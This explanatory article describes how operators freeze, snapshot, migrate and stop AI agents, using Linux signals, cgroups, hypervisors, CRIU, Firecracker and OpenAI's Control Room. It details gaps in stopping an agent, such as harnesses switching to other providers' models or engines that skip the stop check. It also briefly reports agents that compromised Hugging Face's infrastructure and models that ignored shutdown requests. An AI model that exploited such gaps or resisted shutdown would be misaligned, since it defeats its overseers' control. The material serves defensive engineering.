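# How Operators Pause, Move and Snapshot Running AI Agents

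## What an AI agent consists of and what its operator can reach

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software so that it can carry out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and calling other services until it finishes. Its parts usually run on several computers, often owned by different companies. An operator is whoever controls one of these computers, or the software on it that runs the agent. Operators can freeze an agent, save a copy of its running state, restart it from that copy later, or move it to another machine. They can do this *transparently*, meaning from outside, without changing the agent's programs or needing them to do anything.

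The techniques are much older than language models. In 1983, Michael Powell and Barton Miller described moving running programs between computers. Agents are harder to pause, move and snapshot than most programs because their state is spread across the memory of a rented virtual machine, a text log, a model company's servers, and services that the agent's operator doesn't control.

### The parts of a running agent

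The *model weights* are the numbers that training produced. They are stored in files and don't change while the agent works. A *model server* loads them onto GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and turns incoming text into a reply. The model does no work for the agent between requests. The server also keeps a KV cache, the intermediate results for a conversation, so it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text.

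The *harness* is an ordinary program that sends text to the model, reads its replies and runs the tools they call for. The agent's commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own file system. Files and installed packages accumulate on the sandbox's disk, and its memory holds any running programs that the agent has started. Open network connections link these parts to one another and to outside services such as a code host or a database.

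Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a small job through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness, which runs on the user's own machine, puts together its instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, and sends all of it to the model server. The reply calls for a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, now a little longer. This repeats until a reply contains a message for the user and no further command. One such exchange, with a model reply, the tools it called for and their results, is a *turn*. (Bolin uses the word more broadly, for everything between the user's message and the final answer.)

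Codex resends the full conversation with each request, although the server would let it refer to an earlier response instead. The agent can therefore continue from the copy of the conversation on the user's machine. The server's cache makes the next reply cheaper, but the agent doesn't need it.

### Harness inside the sandbox, harness outside it

Engineers connect the harness and the sandbox in one of two ways. In the arrangement that *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls "agent in a sandbox", the harness runs in the same container or virtual machine as the agent's commands. In the other, "agent with a sandbox", the harness runs on another machine and sends each command to the sandbox over the network.

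Suppose that the diagram agent is working in a rented sandbox. By now it has edited the README, installed a drawing package, started a small web server to preview the page and pushed a branch to a code host. Its state then sits in these places:

| Piece of state | Harness inside | Harness outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, KV cache | Model server | Model server |
| Conversation, pending approvals | Sandbox | Harness's machine, or a log that it writes to |
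| Key for calling the model | Sandbox | Harness's machine |
| Edited README, drawing package | Sandbox disk | Sandbox disk |
| Running preview server | Sandbox memory | Sandbox memory |
| Agent's end of the connection to the model | Sandbox | Harness's machine |
| Pushed branch | Code host | Code host |

If the harness runs inside the sandbox, one copy of the sandbox captures the conversation and the files at the same moment. If it runs outside, the operator has to save them separately and keep them in sync, and every command has to go over the network. However, Chase (2026) points out in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* that with the harness outside, a sandbox failure doesn't destroy the agent's own state, and the keys stay away from code that the model wrote.

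Anthropic's engineers first put the harness, the sandbox and the session log (the record of everything that had happened) in a single container, and they lost the session when the container failed, according to *Scaling Managed Agents*. They then moved the harness and the log out of the container. Now, if a container fails, the harness catches the failure as a tool error and passes it to the model, which can retry in a new container. If the harness fails, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* recommends the same separation for the same reason.

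This design makes the agent more reliable but harder to stop. Destroying the sandbox causes an ordinary tool error, and the usual fix is to create a new sandbox.

Luzzardi argues in *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox* that keeping the harness outside also saves money, because it can put the sandbox to sleep whenever no command is running. A harness inside the sandbox can't wake it, but someone outside can both suspend and wake it, though Chase lists the waking step as extra logic that engineers have to write. Luzzardi's claim that with the harness inside "you can't suspend the thing the loop is running on" is therefore too strong if taken literally. But an inside harness can't keep calling the model while the sandbox sleeps.

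### Suspension, snapshots and what they are not

*Suspension* stops execution while keeping the state, so that a program can later continue from the instruction it had reached. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of running state. Many tools call it a checkpoint, but AI developers also use that word for saved model weights. Taking a snapshot can involve a suspension. Wu and colleagues note that the sandbox company E2B has to pause a virtual machine before taking a snapshot of it.

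To *restore* is to start execution again from a snapshot. A *rollback* replaces the current state with an earlier snapshot, so whatever the agent did in the sandbox after that snapshot is lost. A *fork* starts two or more running copies from one snapshot, which then run independently. Temporal, whose software keeps long jobs going through crashes, forks an agent by pausing the original, snapshotting its workspace and starting a second agent with the same conversation history. *Live migration* moves a running virtual machine to another host, stopping it only briefly.

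Killing a process, by contrast, ends the program, and the operating system reclaims its memory. The edited README remains on disk, but the preview server is gone, so an operator can't resume it and can only start it afresh.

Saving only the chat history is inadequate for a different reason. The history records that the agent installed a drawing package and started a preview server, but a new sandbox contains neither. Wu and colleagues took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed in a clean run, interrupted each at a random point, and resumed it from the chat history alone. With a live model, the agent completed only 28% of them, evidently by redoing lost work.

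The *recovery boundary*, the line between the state that a restore brings back and the state that it leaves as it is, differs from product to product, and customers can't tell from a product's terms alone where it lies. In OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, a "snapshot" means saved workspace contents that seed a fresh sandbox. A separate object holds the harness's state, including the model's messages and any pending approvals. Restoring the saved files brings back a README but not a running preview server, and OpenAI's snapshots also leave out remote storage mounted in the sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, by contrast, describes sandboxes from the company Daytona that customers can pause and restore "with full state preserved".

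### Why a lower layer can stop a higher one

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, lets each process use a processor briefly, then takes the processor back and gives it to another process. To suspend a process, the kernel stops giving it processor time. The suspended process can't override this, because it can't execute any instructions without a processor.

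A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates and gives a separate view of files and the network. All containers on a machine share its kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A *hypervisor* runs beneath that kernel and divides the physical processors and memory among virtual machines, much as a kernel divides them among processes. A *microVM* is a virtual machine with few devices, so that it starts and saves quickly. When a hypervisor stops a virtual machine, the kernel inside and all its processes stop too. The hypervisor can usually also read all of the virtual machine's memory, so it can copy a running system even if that system has no feature for copying itself.

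Crab, which Wu and colleagues built, runs on the host, treats the agent as a black box and leaves its code unchanged. It tracks what each turn changes in the sandbox's files and processes, and saves the state required for a later restore.

All of this holds only while the lower layer is uncompromised. A program that gained control of the host's kernel would run at the same level as the operator's tools, and the operator could no longer trust a freeze command or the machine's report that it had worked. Containers are more exposed to this risk than virtual machines because their processes interact directly with the shared kernel. The operator would then have to act at a lower level, through the hypervisor or by disconnecting the power and network cables. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today in September 2026 that this could be "trivially easy" for a single building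 or data centre.

A harness that runs outside the sandbox can hold permissions that the agent's commands lack. If the harness runs inside, no part of the agent can effectively have more privileges than its command-line tool, as Nuno Campos of Witan Labs remarks in Chase's article. A stop button in a harness inside the sandbox is only as dependable as the sandbox's contents, whereas a freeze from the host doesn't rely on them.

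### The sandbox operator and the model operator

Red Hat describes an agent as nested layers, from infrastructure through sandbox and harness to the model, each with a different owner. In practice, who runs each layer varies by product. With Codex CLI, the harness and files are on the user's machine, and OpenAI serves the model. In its newer Agents API, OpenAI also runs the harness and manages sessions and recovery, while the customer chooses where the sandbox runs. Anthropic's similar service, Claude Managed Agents, lets the customer keep the sandbox on its own machines or rent one from Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel.

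Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how such a split works. Anthropic places each session in a queue, and a program on the customer's side, the worker, claims the session. The model runs at Anthropic and requests tool calls. The worker executes each call locally and posts the result back.

The two companies therefore control different parts of the agent. Anthropic can withhold further replies. It also stores the event history and offers a way to interrupt a session, according to its *Claude Managed Agents overview*. But it does not control what happens inside the customer's sandbox. Anthropic's *Security model* states that the company does not inspect the sandbox image and cannot see what the worker does with session content after delivery. If the agent has started a long-running program in the sandbox, that program keeps running after the model stops replying.

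The customer, or the sandbox company it rents from, can freeze that program, copy its memory and cut its network access. The customer can also revoke the key that the worker uses to collect work, which takes effect on the worker's next call. None of this affects the weights, the model server or the history at Anthropic. If no worker is connected, a new session waits in the queue instead of failing, and a worker that reconnects can pick it up.

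*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats this division as the central difficulty in regulating agents, because many actors share control and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The model operator has limited power to stop an agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness cut off from one company's model can switch to another's. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That may be true for a harness running on machines nobody has identified, but it is much too pessimistic for a company that runs the harness itself and knows which machines it is on.

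### Why operators use these operations

Most reasons for pausing an agent are mundane, and the most common is to save money. Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, a build or a person's approval, and an idle sandbox still occupies a machine. Luzzardi's company, Mendral, suspends its sandboxes whenever the agent is not running a command. He reports that they resume in 25 milliseconds, though this is the company's figure for its own setup, not an independent measurement.

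Live migration also lets the operator clear a host for repairs or new software without ending the work on it. Cloud companies sell some capacity cheaply on the condition that they can take it back at short notice, and a snapshot lets an agent continue elsewhere when that happens. Crashes matter more for agents than for chatbots because an agent's task can run to hundreds of turns, and without a snapshot the agent has to start over. Wu and colleagues also describe a use in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Some forms of it try several continuations from the same intermediate point, and forking the sandbox there avoids repeating the shared beginning each time.

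An operator may also want to roll a sandbox back after a destructive command, or freeze an agent that is doing harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Perez's account, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could freeze the agents where they ran.

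A freeze from the host also works whether or not the model obeys an instruction to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the seven models tested complied with shutdown requests in every scenario, though most of them rarely failed to.

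## Pausing an agent by freezing its environment or refusing it model output

An operator can pause an agent by freezing the environment its programs run in, or by refusing it further replies from the model. Refusing replies leaves the programs running, but the harness has nothing new to do.

The difference matters most for work already under way. Suppose an agent buys parts for a workshop. It has started a background script in its sandbox that checks a supplier's prices every minute and copies them to a shared spreadsheet. It is also halfway through a purchase order. The supplier requires one request to reserve the parts and a second to confirm the purchase and charge the workshop, and the agent has sent only the first.

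### The stop signal

The simplest way to freeze a program on Linux, the operating system inside most sandboxes, is to send it the SIGSTOP signal. A signal is a short numbered message that the kernel delivers to a process. A program can handle most signals with its own code or ignore them, but it can't catch, block or ignore SIGSTOP. The kernel itself stops the process by taking all of its threads (the separate sequences of instructions within it) off the processors. Another signal, SIGCONT, resumes the process.

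The sender must run under the same user account as the target or have administrator rights. The same rights are enough to send SIGCONT, so any other program under the agent's account can undo the pause. A thread that is executing normally stops within milliseconds. A thread waiting inside the kernel for a disk stops when the wait ends, but it runs none of the program's own code in the meantime.

SIGSTOP pauses only one process or group of related processes, not everything the agent has started. If the operator stops only the harness, the price script keeps running. To pause everything, the operator has to find and signal every process, and one that is still running can start another before the operator finishes.

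Programs can also notice this kind of pause and behave differently because of it. The kernel notifies a process's parent when the process stops, and the stopped program can run its own code when SIGCONT arrives. The Linux kernel's *freezer subsystem*, a guide to an early version of the tool described next, gives an example with bash, the common command-line program. A user starts one bash inside another, then stops and continues the inner one from an unrelated window. The inner bash exits, which causes the outer one to exit too. Debuggers have similar problems.

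### The cgroup freezer

A cgroup, or control group, is a set of processes whose combined resource use the kernel tracks and limits. Container software gives each container a cgroup, and a new process starts in the same cgroup as its parent, so the price script is normally in the container's cgroup and the operator doesn't have to look for it. Docker, a popular container program, uses the cgroup freezer for its pause command.

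To freeze a group of processes, the operator writes "1" to the group's cgroup.freeze file, and the Linux kernel begins stopping every process in that group and in any groups beneath it. When all of them have stopped, the kernel changes the "frozen" value in another file, cgroup.events, to "1" and issues a notification. Roman Gushchin, who wrote this version of the freezer in 2019, described the interface as asynchronous, with one file holding the desired state, the other holding the actual state, and no intermediate state.

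A script that writes to the first file and immediately reports success may therefore be reporting a pause that hasn't happened yet. The wait usually lasts milliseconds, but it has no upper limit. For example, a process waiting for an unresponsive network file server can keep the group from reaching the frozen state, even though the other processes have stopped.

Writing to cgroup.freeze normally requires administrator rights on the host, although an administrator can delegate part of the group tree to another account. A group stays frozen while any group above it is frozen. A sandbox company can therefore freeze a customer's sandbox from a higher group, and the customer can't undo it by unfreezing lower groups.

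Programs can't block the freeze, and they receive no signal revealing it. The bash example above works as expected with the freezer, according to the Linux kernel's documentation. A program can still detect the pause afterwards from the jump in the clock.

The freeze applies to the group, so the operator also has to control who can change its membership. Anyone with sufficient rights can set a frozen process running again by moving it out of the group, and a process moved into the group stops. Frozen processes can still be killed. Writing to the group's cgroup.kill file ends every process in it, including any that are starting at that moment. The operator can therefore freeze an agent, copy whatever is needed and then end it without letting it run again.

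A frozen sandbox uses no processor time, but it still occupies memory. The operator can ask the kernel to reclaim some of that memory, though the kernel may reclaim more or less than requested.

### The ptrace interrupt

Debuggers use the *ptrace* interface, which lets one program, the tracer, attach to another, stop it, read or change its memory, and let it continue. In the current interface, the tracer attaches with PTRACE_SEIZE, which leaves the target running, and then stops a thread with PTRACE_INTERRUPT, which doesn't send SIGSTOP. It has to attach to each thread separately and check for threads created in the meantime. An interrupt takes effect about as quickly as a signal and, like a signal, can be delayed if the thread is waiting on a disk.

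The tracer needs to run under the target's account or hold a special tracing privilege, and many Linux systems let an ordinary program trace only its own children. A program can also block tracers from its own account, as programs that hold passwords often do, but this doesn't keep out an administrator. Each thread can have only one tracer, so attaching fails if a debugger is already attached. Once the tracer has attached, the target can't block the interrupt. While running, the target can detect the tracer by reading its own status file.

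This method is a poor choice for a long pause because if the tracer crashes, the kernel normally detaches it and lets the target resume running. However, the method gives the tracer access to the processor's registers, which hold the values a thread is working on at that instant. Tools that save individual processes need those values, and they need the process paused only while they collect them.

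### Pausing virtual processors

If the sandbox is a virtual machine, the hypervisor can pause all of it. On a typical Linux host, each virtual processor is an ordinary thread that executes the virtual machine's code and returns to the hypervisor from time to time. To pause the machine, the hypervisor interrupts these threads and keeps them from returning to the machine's code, so everything inside stops between instructions.

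The operator needs control of the hypervisor on the host to pause a virtual machine. Administrator rights inside the virtual machine aren't enough to order the pause or prevent it. A customer who rents the virtual machine usually has no access to the hypervisor and has to use the provider's pause function, if there is one.

The hypervisor pauses the virtual machine without warning, usually stopping its virtual processors within milliseconds. As with the cgroup freezer, the programs inside can detect the pause only afterwards, from the clock. The hypervisor doesn't need the processes inside to reach a suitable stopping point, so a process stuck waiting for a file server, which could delay the cgroup freezer indefinitely, doesn't delay the pause.

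### What continues after a freeze

None of these methods stops everything the agent has started. When a container is frozen, the host's kernel keeps running. The kernel usually holds file writes in memory and puts them on the disk later, so changes the agent made before the freeze can reach the disk after it. For each group, the Linux kernel keeps one counter for modified file data it hasn't begun to write to the disk and another for data it is writing now. An operator who plans to copy the disk can watch both counters fall.

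Network traffic behaves the same way. A program hands its outgoing data to the kernel, which holds the data in a buffer until it can send it. If the agent's program had handed over the order confirmation just before the freeze, the host's kernel would still send it, and the workshop would pay for the parts.

Pausing a virtual machine also stops its own kernel, so unwritten file data and unsent network data stay in the machine's memory until it resumes. Only requests that have already reached the virtual disk or network card can still complete. QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, waits for outstanding disk requests to finish as part of the pause.

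A GPU also keeps running work that a program launched before it was frozen, although the frozen program can't launch more. An operator can avoid this by first using a tool that locks the program's GPU calls and waits for the GPU's queue to empty. Most agents' sandboxes have no GPU, so this matters mainly to the operators of model servers.

A freeze also doesn't stop work that the agent started on other machines. A database keeps running a long query the agent sent, and a code host keeps testing a branch the agent pushed. The model server may keep generating a reply that the frozen harness can't read. On the agent's own machine, the freeze doesn't stop processes outside the frozen group, including any that a scheduling service started at the agent's request.

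### How OpenAI's Control Room refuses model output

The operator of the model can't freeze the workshop's sandbox, but it can stop sending model output to the harness. The best-documented system for this is one OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026 for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service for tracking and stopping every research job that uses inference (running a trained model to get output). These jobs include agents in training and evaluation, as well as data processing.

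The system has three parts. The workload is the code that researchers write and run for a job, such as a reinforcement learning experiment. The inference engine is the model running on GPUs. The Control Room service keeps a record of jobs and determines whether each may continue. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that one job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs.

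ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. The job registers with Control Room and asks for an identifier. Registration links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. The job attaches the identifier to each request that it sends to an inference engine.
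4. Before it answers, the engine checks with Control Room that the job may still run.
5. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The next time the engine checks, Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses the request.

The job's own code keeps running and can still send requests, but it gets no output from any engine or model under that identifier. Other jobs on the same engines are unaffected, which makes the system much easier to use than a power switch. Vermeer, the RAND researcher, told USA Today that a company that shuts off a data centre stops all the work in it and risks liability and angry customers, so it might rationally decide not to act. Stopping one research job does far less damage, so an operator can reasonably do it on weaker evidence.

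OpenAI put the stop function in its inference code rather than in the job code. All research inference has to pass through a small number of code paths, which OpenAI deploys more centrally and uniformly than job code, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), so a check there works even when the job code is broken. Many teams write the job code and change it often, and some of it has bugs. A stop function in that code would work only if each team built it correctly and kept it working.

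This holds only if every engine makes the check, because an engine launched without it would keep answering a stopped job. OpenAI says it uses both ordinary programs and AI agents to continuously sweep its infrastructure for such engines, whether they were launched by accident or on purpose. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company hasn't published an independent assessment showing that it has closed every way around the check.

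Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or the models that OpenAI sells to developers. OpenAI says its systems for serving customers are already more centralised and that it can quickly take a model offline there. Diario TI notes that the company doesn't say how long this takes.

### Why a stop can take 35 seconds

OpenAI says a job can continue to make progress for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop it. The delay occurs because permissions from Control Room, the central service, are cached and can be reused for a short time, so some requests go ahead on a permission granted earlier. The engines handle so many requests that checking each one with Control Room would overload it or slow everything down.

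In a simple version of such a cache, an engine reuses each permission for *T* seconds. If the stop order arrives *s* seconds after the engine last checked, the engine keeps serving the job for another *T* − *s* seconds. The delay is longest, at *T* seconds, when the order arrives just after a check, and it averages *T*/2 seconds if orders arrive at random moments.

Caching permissions greatly reduces the number of checks. Suppose, for illustration, that a job sends 50 requests a second to one engine. Without a cache, the engine makes 50 checks a second. If it reuses each permission for 30 seconds, it makes one check every 30 seconds, which is 1,500 times fewer. That reduction shows why OpenAI would accept a delay before a stop takes effect. The company says it is working to bring the delay down to zero. One general way to do that is to send stop orders to the engines as they are issued, so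 that an engine doesn't have to wait for an old permission to expire.

Thirty-five seconds is a short time for a person to review an alert, but an agent whose turns take five seconds each can complete seven more turns in that time. A hypervisor would normally have stopped the sandbox before the first of those turns ended.

A check before each request doesn't interrupt a reply that the engine has already started, and a long reply can take more than 35 seconds to generate. The stated maximum would hold in every case only if the engine also cut off such replies or the system kept replies short. Neither Diario TI nor ETV Bharat mentions either measure.

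The 35-second figure excludes the time it takes to decide to intervene. OpenAI counts from "a decision to intervene", which in practice means from when Control Room receives the order. That is a fair way to measure the mechanism, but the decision can take far longer. In September 2026, staff ended a training run by hand two and a half hours after a monitor raised an alert.

All of these numbers come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has verified them. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used Control Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms. The design is simple enough to make the basic claim believable, but only a test could show whether the 35-second figure holds under heavy load or during a partial network failure.

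### What failing closed costs

An engine that relies on a central check needs a rule for when the central service doesn't respond. If the engine *fails open*, it keeps generating output. Research continues through an outage, but so does any job that someone urgently needs to stop, and anyone who can knock out the service can disable the stop function. If the engine *fails closed*, it refuses to generate output.

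OpenAI chose to make the engines fail closed, so they reject all research requests while Control Room is down, whether because of a bug or because someone has deliberately disabled it. By the time of the announcement, this applied to all research jobs that use frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the rest within days.

The drawback is that a fault in one service halts harmless jobs along with dangerous ones. Their GPUs sit idle, and jobs that aren't written to handle a refusal may crash and lose work. An attacker who takes the service down can no longer keep a dangerous job running that way, but can still halt the company's research. For research on frontier models this seems like the right choice, because an hour of lost research can be made up. The decision would be harder for a service that hospitals or banks depended on.

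OpenAI hasn't reported an outage of Control Room, but faults in its other management systems give a rough idea of how long one might last. In July 2025, engineers deployed a faulty code change to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some of the models customers were using. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), one model had trouble for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35.

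Restarting after a halt has its own risks. In another incident, a safeguard had paused some of the software that assigns computing capacity to models. Meanwhile, other automated systems kept queuing changes for it based on information that had gone out of date. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI. Jobs that Control Room has refused could cause a similar rush if they all retry as soon as it comes back. *ChatGPT Down?* (Ganglani, 2026) recommends that applications calling a model take the usual precaution of adding a random delay before each retry, so that the requests don't all arrive together.

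### The workshop's agent under each kind of pause

Suppose that the workshop freezes both the sandbox and the harness, or alternatively that the model company refuses further output. The results differ as follows:

| | Freeze | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Price script | Stops | Keeps running |
| Order, if one program sends both requests | Stops after the reservation | Goes through |
| Order, if the model must ask for the second request | Stops after the reservation | Stops after the reservation |
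| Reply already in progress | Server may finish it, but the harness can't act on it | Harness may receive it and act on it |
| Harness | Stops | Keeps running and receives an error |
| Calls to another company's model | Stop | Remain possible |

Whether refusing model output stops the order depends on how the agent divides its work. If the model wrote a short program to reserve the parts and then confirm the purchase, the program no longer needs the model, so the purchase goes through despite the refusal. If the model instead issues each request as a separate command, it has to produce another reply before the purchase can be confirmed, and the refusal prevents that. The model company usually can't tell which situation it is dealing with.

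The freeze stops the order in both cases, unless the program has already sent the confirmation. But the supplier is left holding parts for a customer that has stopped responding. If the reservation lasts an hour and the workshop unfreezes the agent the next day, the program will resume where it stopped and try to confirm a reservation that no longer exists.

After a refusal, the harness is still running, so it can save its log, stop the price script and cancel the reservation if its engineers wrote code to do these things without the model. Otherwise, it may retry until it exits and lose anything it held only in memory. A frozen harness can't do this cleanup, but it keeps what it has in memory.

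When the harness and the sandbox run on separate machines, an operator who controls both should generally freeze the harness first. If the operator freezes only the sandbox, the harness's next command eventually fails, and a harness like Anthropic's may then replace the sandbox and let the model continue.

### Harnesses that switch to another model

Refusal has a similar weakness, because the harness may switch to another company's model. Engineers often build in this feature to keep an application working through an outage, and Ganglani recommends it for when OpenAI's service fails. A harness with this feature will respond to a deliberate refusal as it would to an outage, unless its engineers have programmed it to treat the two differently. The workshop's agent could therefore lose access to one model and confirm its order using another, without anyone having intended to defeat the stop.

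A harness could also try many providers in turn. Nguyen's example in USA Today starts with OpenAI, goes through Anthropic, Amazon, Google and xAI, and ends with a Chinese model. He said a harness is only 20 to 30 lines of code. Commercial harnesses are much larger, but a minimal one can be that short, and the code that selects a model is a small part of it.

Control Room prevents a stopped agent from switching to another model inside OpenAI's research infrastructure, because a stopped identifier gets no output from any model there. It can't make an outside company refuse the same job. According to Diario TI, the training run that OpenAI ended by hand in September 2026 involved an agent that had consulted an external chatbot. Control Room could have cut that agent off from the OpenAI model driving it, but its check would not have applied to the chatbot's replies.

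The operator of the harness can block more models than any single model company can, by sending all model requests through one gateway, a server that holds the keys for every provider, and blocking the harness's other routes to the internet. A refusal at the gateway then applies to all the providers at once. This doesn't cover a model that runs on the same machine as the harness, which needs neither a key nor a network connection. To stop an agent that uses such a model, the operator has to freeze the machine or the processes on it.

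## Saving and restoring the memory and disk of a sandbox

An operator who wants to free a frozen sandbox's memory, or continue its work on another machine, has to write the sandbox's state to storage and rebuild it later. CRIU does this for ordinary Linux processes, Firecracker for a whole microVM, and gVisor for a container that runs on a substitute kernel.

### Processes and containers with CRIU

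CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) saves a process and all its descendants. Part of what makes up a process, such as its list of open files, sits inside the host's kernel, which CRIU doesn't copy. It has to collect these details one by one, mostly from /proc, a directory through which Linux exposes information about running processes, according to CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore*. To save the workshop agent's price script, it would work as follows:

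1. CRIU finds the script and every process it has started, and freezes them so that nothing changes during the copy.
2. It reads which files and pipes each process has open, and a map of the memory each process uses.
3. It attaches to each process through ptrace and injects a small piece of code. Red Hat's *CRIU* explains that this code runs inside the process and writes its memory pages to image files.
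4. It saves the registers, user credentials and other details in separate files, which are much smaller.
5. It removes the injected code, then ends the processes or lets them continue.

To restore the script, CRIU creates new processes with the original process IDs and parent-child relationships. It reopens their files at the saved positions and puts the memory back at its old addresses, because the program's data refers to those addresses. It then loads the saved registers, and the script continues from its next instruction. If another process already uses one of the IDs, the restore fails. Containers mostly avoid this because each can have its own set of process IDs.

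CRIU doesn't copy the contents of ordinary files. It records which files the script had open and its position in each, and those files must be on the destination when the script is restored. Operators therefore need another tool to save the file system. Crab, by Wu and colleagues, uses ZFS, a file system that can save its own state at a given moment.

CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* explains that, by default, CRIU can save a set of processes only if they have no connections to anything outside the set. If the price script is connected to a logging program that isn't part of the copy, the operator has to tell CRIU to ignore the connection and recreate it on restore. File locks also need an option. CRIU can't save a process that has a debugger attached, or most processes that use a hardware device directly, though plugins exist for some GPUs.

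The CRIU project's policy is that anything CRIU saves should be restorable. This is a good policy because if CRIU can't save a program, the operator finds out while the original still exists. However, some problems only show up later. A 2016 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference pointed out that CRIU checks whether the program file has the same size on the destination only during the restore, when the operator may already have stopped the original.

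### MicroVMs with Firecracker

Firecracker is an open-source program from AWS that runs microVMs. A virtual machine is in some ways easier to save than a process, because its kernel is inside the memory the operator copies. Copying that memory also saves the kernel's lists of processes and open files, without Firecracker having to interpret them.

The operator first pauses the virtual machine and then orders a snapshot. According to Firecracker's documentation, this produces a state file, which holds the processor registers and the state of the virtual devices, and a memory file, which holds the memory of the system inside the virtual machine. The operator has to copy the disk separately before resuming the machine. Cortex's *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes* describes a coding-agent service that combines the machine state, memory and disk into one snapshot,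 stores it, and destroys the virtual machine, restoring it when the user comes back.

To restore a sandbox, the operator starts a new Firecracker process and loads the state and memory files. The disk and network interfaces must be available at the same paths as before. The machine comes back paused, and the operator then resumes it.

A snapshot has to save the complete device state, including unfinished operations. The release notes for Firecracker 1.16.0 (2026) describe a bug that appeared when the operator took a snapshot while the guest was sending text to its serial console. After the restore, the guest's driver waited for a device signal that never came, and the console produced no output. The same release also began saving some processor settings that earlier snapshots had left out.

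When Firecracker loads a snapshot, it checks the state file against a checksum, which can catch accidental damage but not deliberate changes. It doesn't check the memory or disk at all. The memory file may contain keys the agent was using, and anyone who can edit that file can change what the agent does after the restore. Operators therefore need to encrypt snapshots and verify where they came from.

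Customers of a cloud service may never handle these files. AWS's *Working with snapshots* describes Lambda MicroVMs, a service that starts each new machine from a Firecracker snapshot of both memory and disk. The snapshot includes background programs that were running when AWS built the image.

### Why memory and disk must come from the same instant

A kernel keeps copies of recently used parts of the disk in memory, including records of which blocks belong to which file. It normally doesn't reread those parts from the disk while it has the copies. This is safe as long as nothing else writes to the disk.

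Now suppose that the operator saves a virtual machine's memory at noon, lets the machine run on, and copies the disk five seconds later. In those five seconds the workshop's agent saves its purchase order:

| | According to memory saved at noon | On the disk copied five seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Block 7 | quotes.txt | quotes.txt |
| Block 8 | Free | orders.csv |

After the restore, the kernel uses its records from noon. The agent can't see orders.csv, and the kernel may put the next new file in block 8, overwriting the order. Depending on what the kernel writes back, the disk may end up with two files assigned to the same block. Both copies were sound, though. If the operator had started a fresh machine from the disk alone, its kernel would have read the current records and found the order.

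Copying the disk first causes the opposite problem. The kernel's records can show a file as already written when the disk copy doesn't contain it.

The bug report *Filesystem errors when loading a firecracker VM snapshot on a different machine*, by CuriousGeorgiy, describes what may be a case of this. The developer restored a virtual machine's memory with a disk rebuilt from a saved container image, and file-system errors followed. Container images store files rather than disk blocks, so a rebuilt disk can hold exactly the same files in different places from the ones recorded in memory.

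The safe order is to pause the machine, save its memory and devices, copy the disk, and only then resume. Disk and network requests already under way can still change the machine's state after the pause. The *Architecture* document for crosvm, another program for running virtual machines, explains that the state can't all be fetched at once, so crosvm also freezes the host programs that carry out these requests, both when saving and when restoring.

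CRIU doesn't restore the host's kernel, so it can't bring back an old record of the disk in this way. But a program's own memory can still fail to match its files. The price script may have counted 40 lines in a file that now has 45, or the file may be gone. For this reason, Arch Linux's copy of the CRIU manual advises operators who leave the original running after a save to take a matching snapshot of the file system. They have to take it before the processes start again.

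### Copying the disk without the memory

Some operators save only the disk. If they copy all its blocks as of one instant, without preparing the programs in the sandbox, the copy is *crash-consistent*, meaning it looks like a disk after a power failure. Data that the kernel hadn't yet written to the disk is missing, and a database may have been halfway through a change. File systems and databases usually keep a log of their changes, which they read the next time they start to complete or undo whatever was unfinished.

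An *application-consistent* copy is one the application prepared for. A database, for example, finishes its current changes, writes everything to disk and holds off further changes until the copy is made. This makes recovery simpler, but it isn't transparent because software inside the sandbox has to take part.

Saving memory as well makes such preparation unnecessary for a full restore, because the memory file contains the unwritten data and a half-finished database change continues where it stopped. However, a restored machine doesn't run recovery code, which runs when a system starts up or opens its files, because it had already done both before it was saved. A disk copy that is five seconds newer than the memory file can therefore ruin a restored machine, although it would be harmless to one that starts afresh.

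VMware's documentation makes a similar distinction. Its software can save a machine's memory without saving an "independent" disk, which is one that the administrator has excluded from snapshots. VMware allows such a snapshot to be used only for analysing how the system inside the machine behaves, not as a backup.

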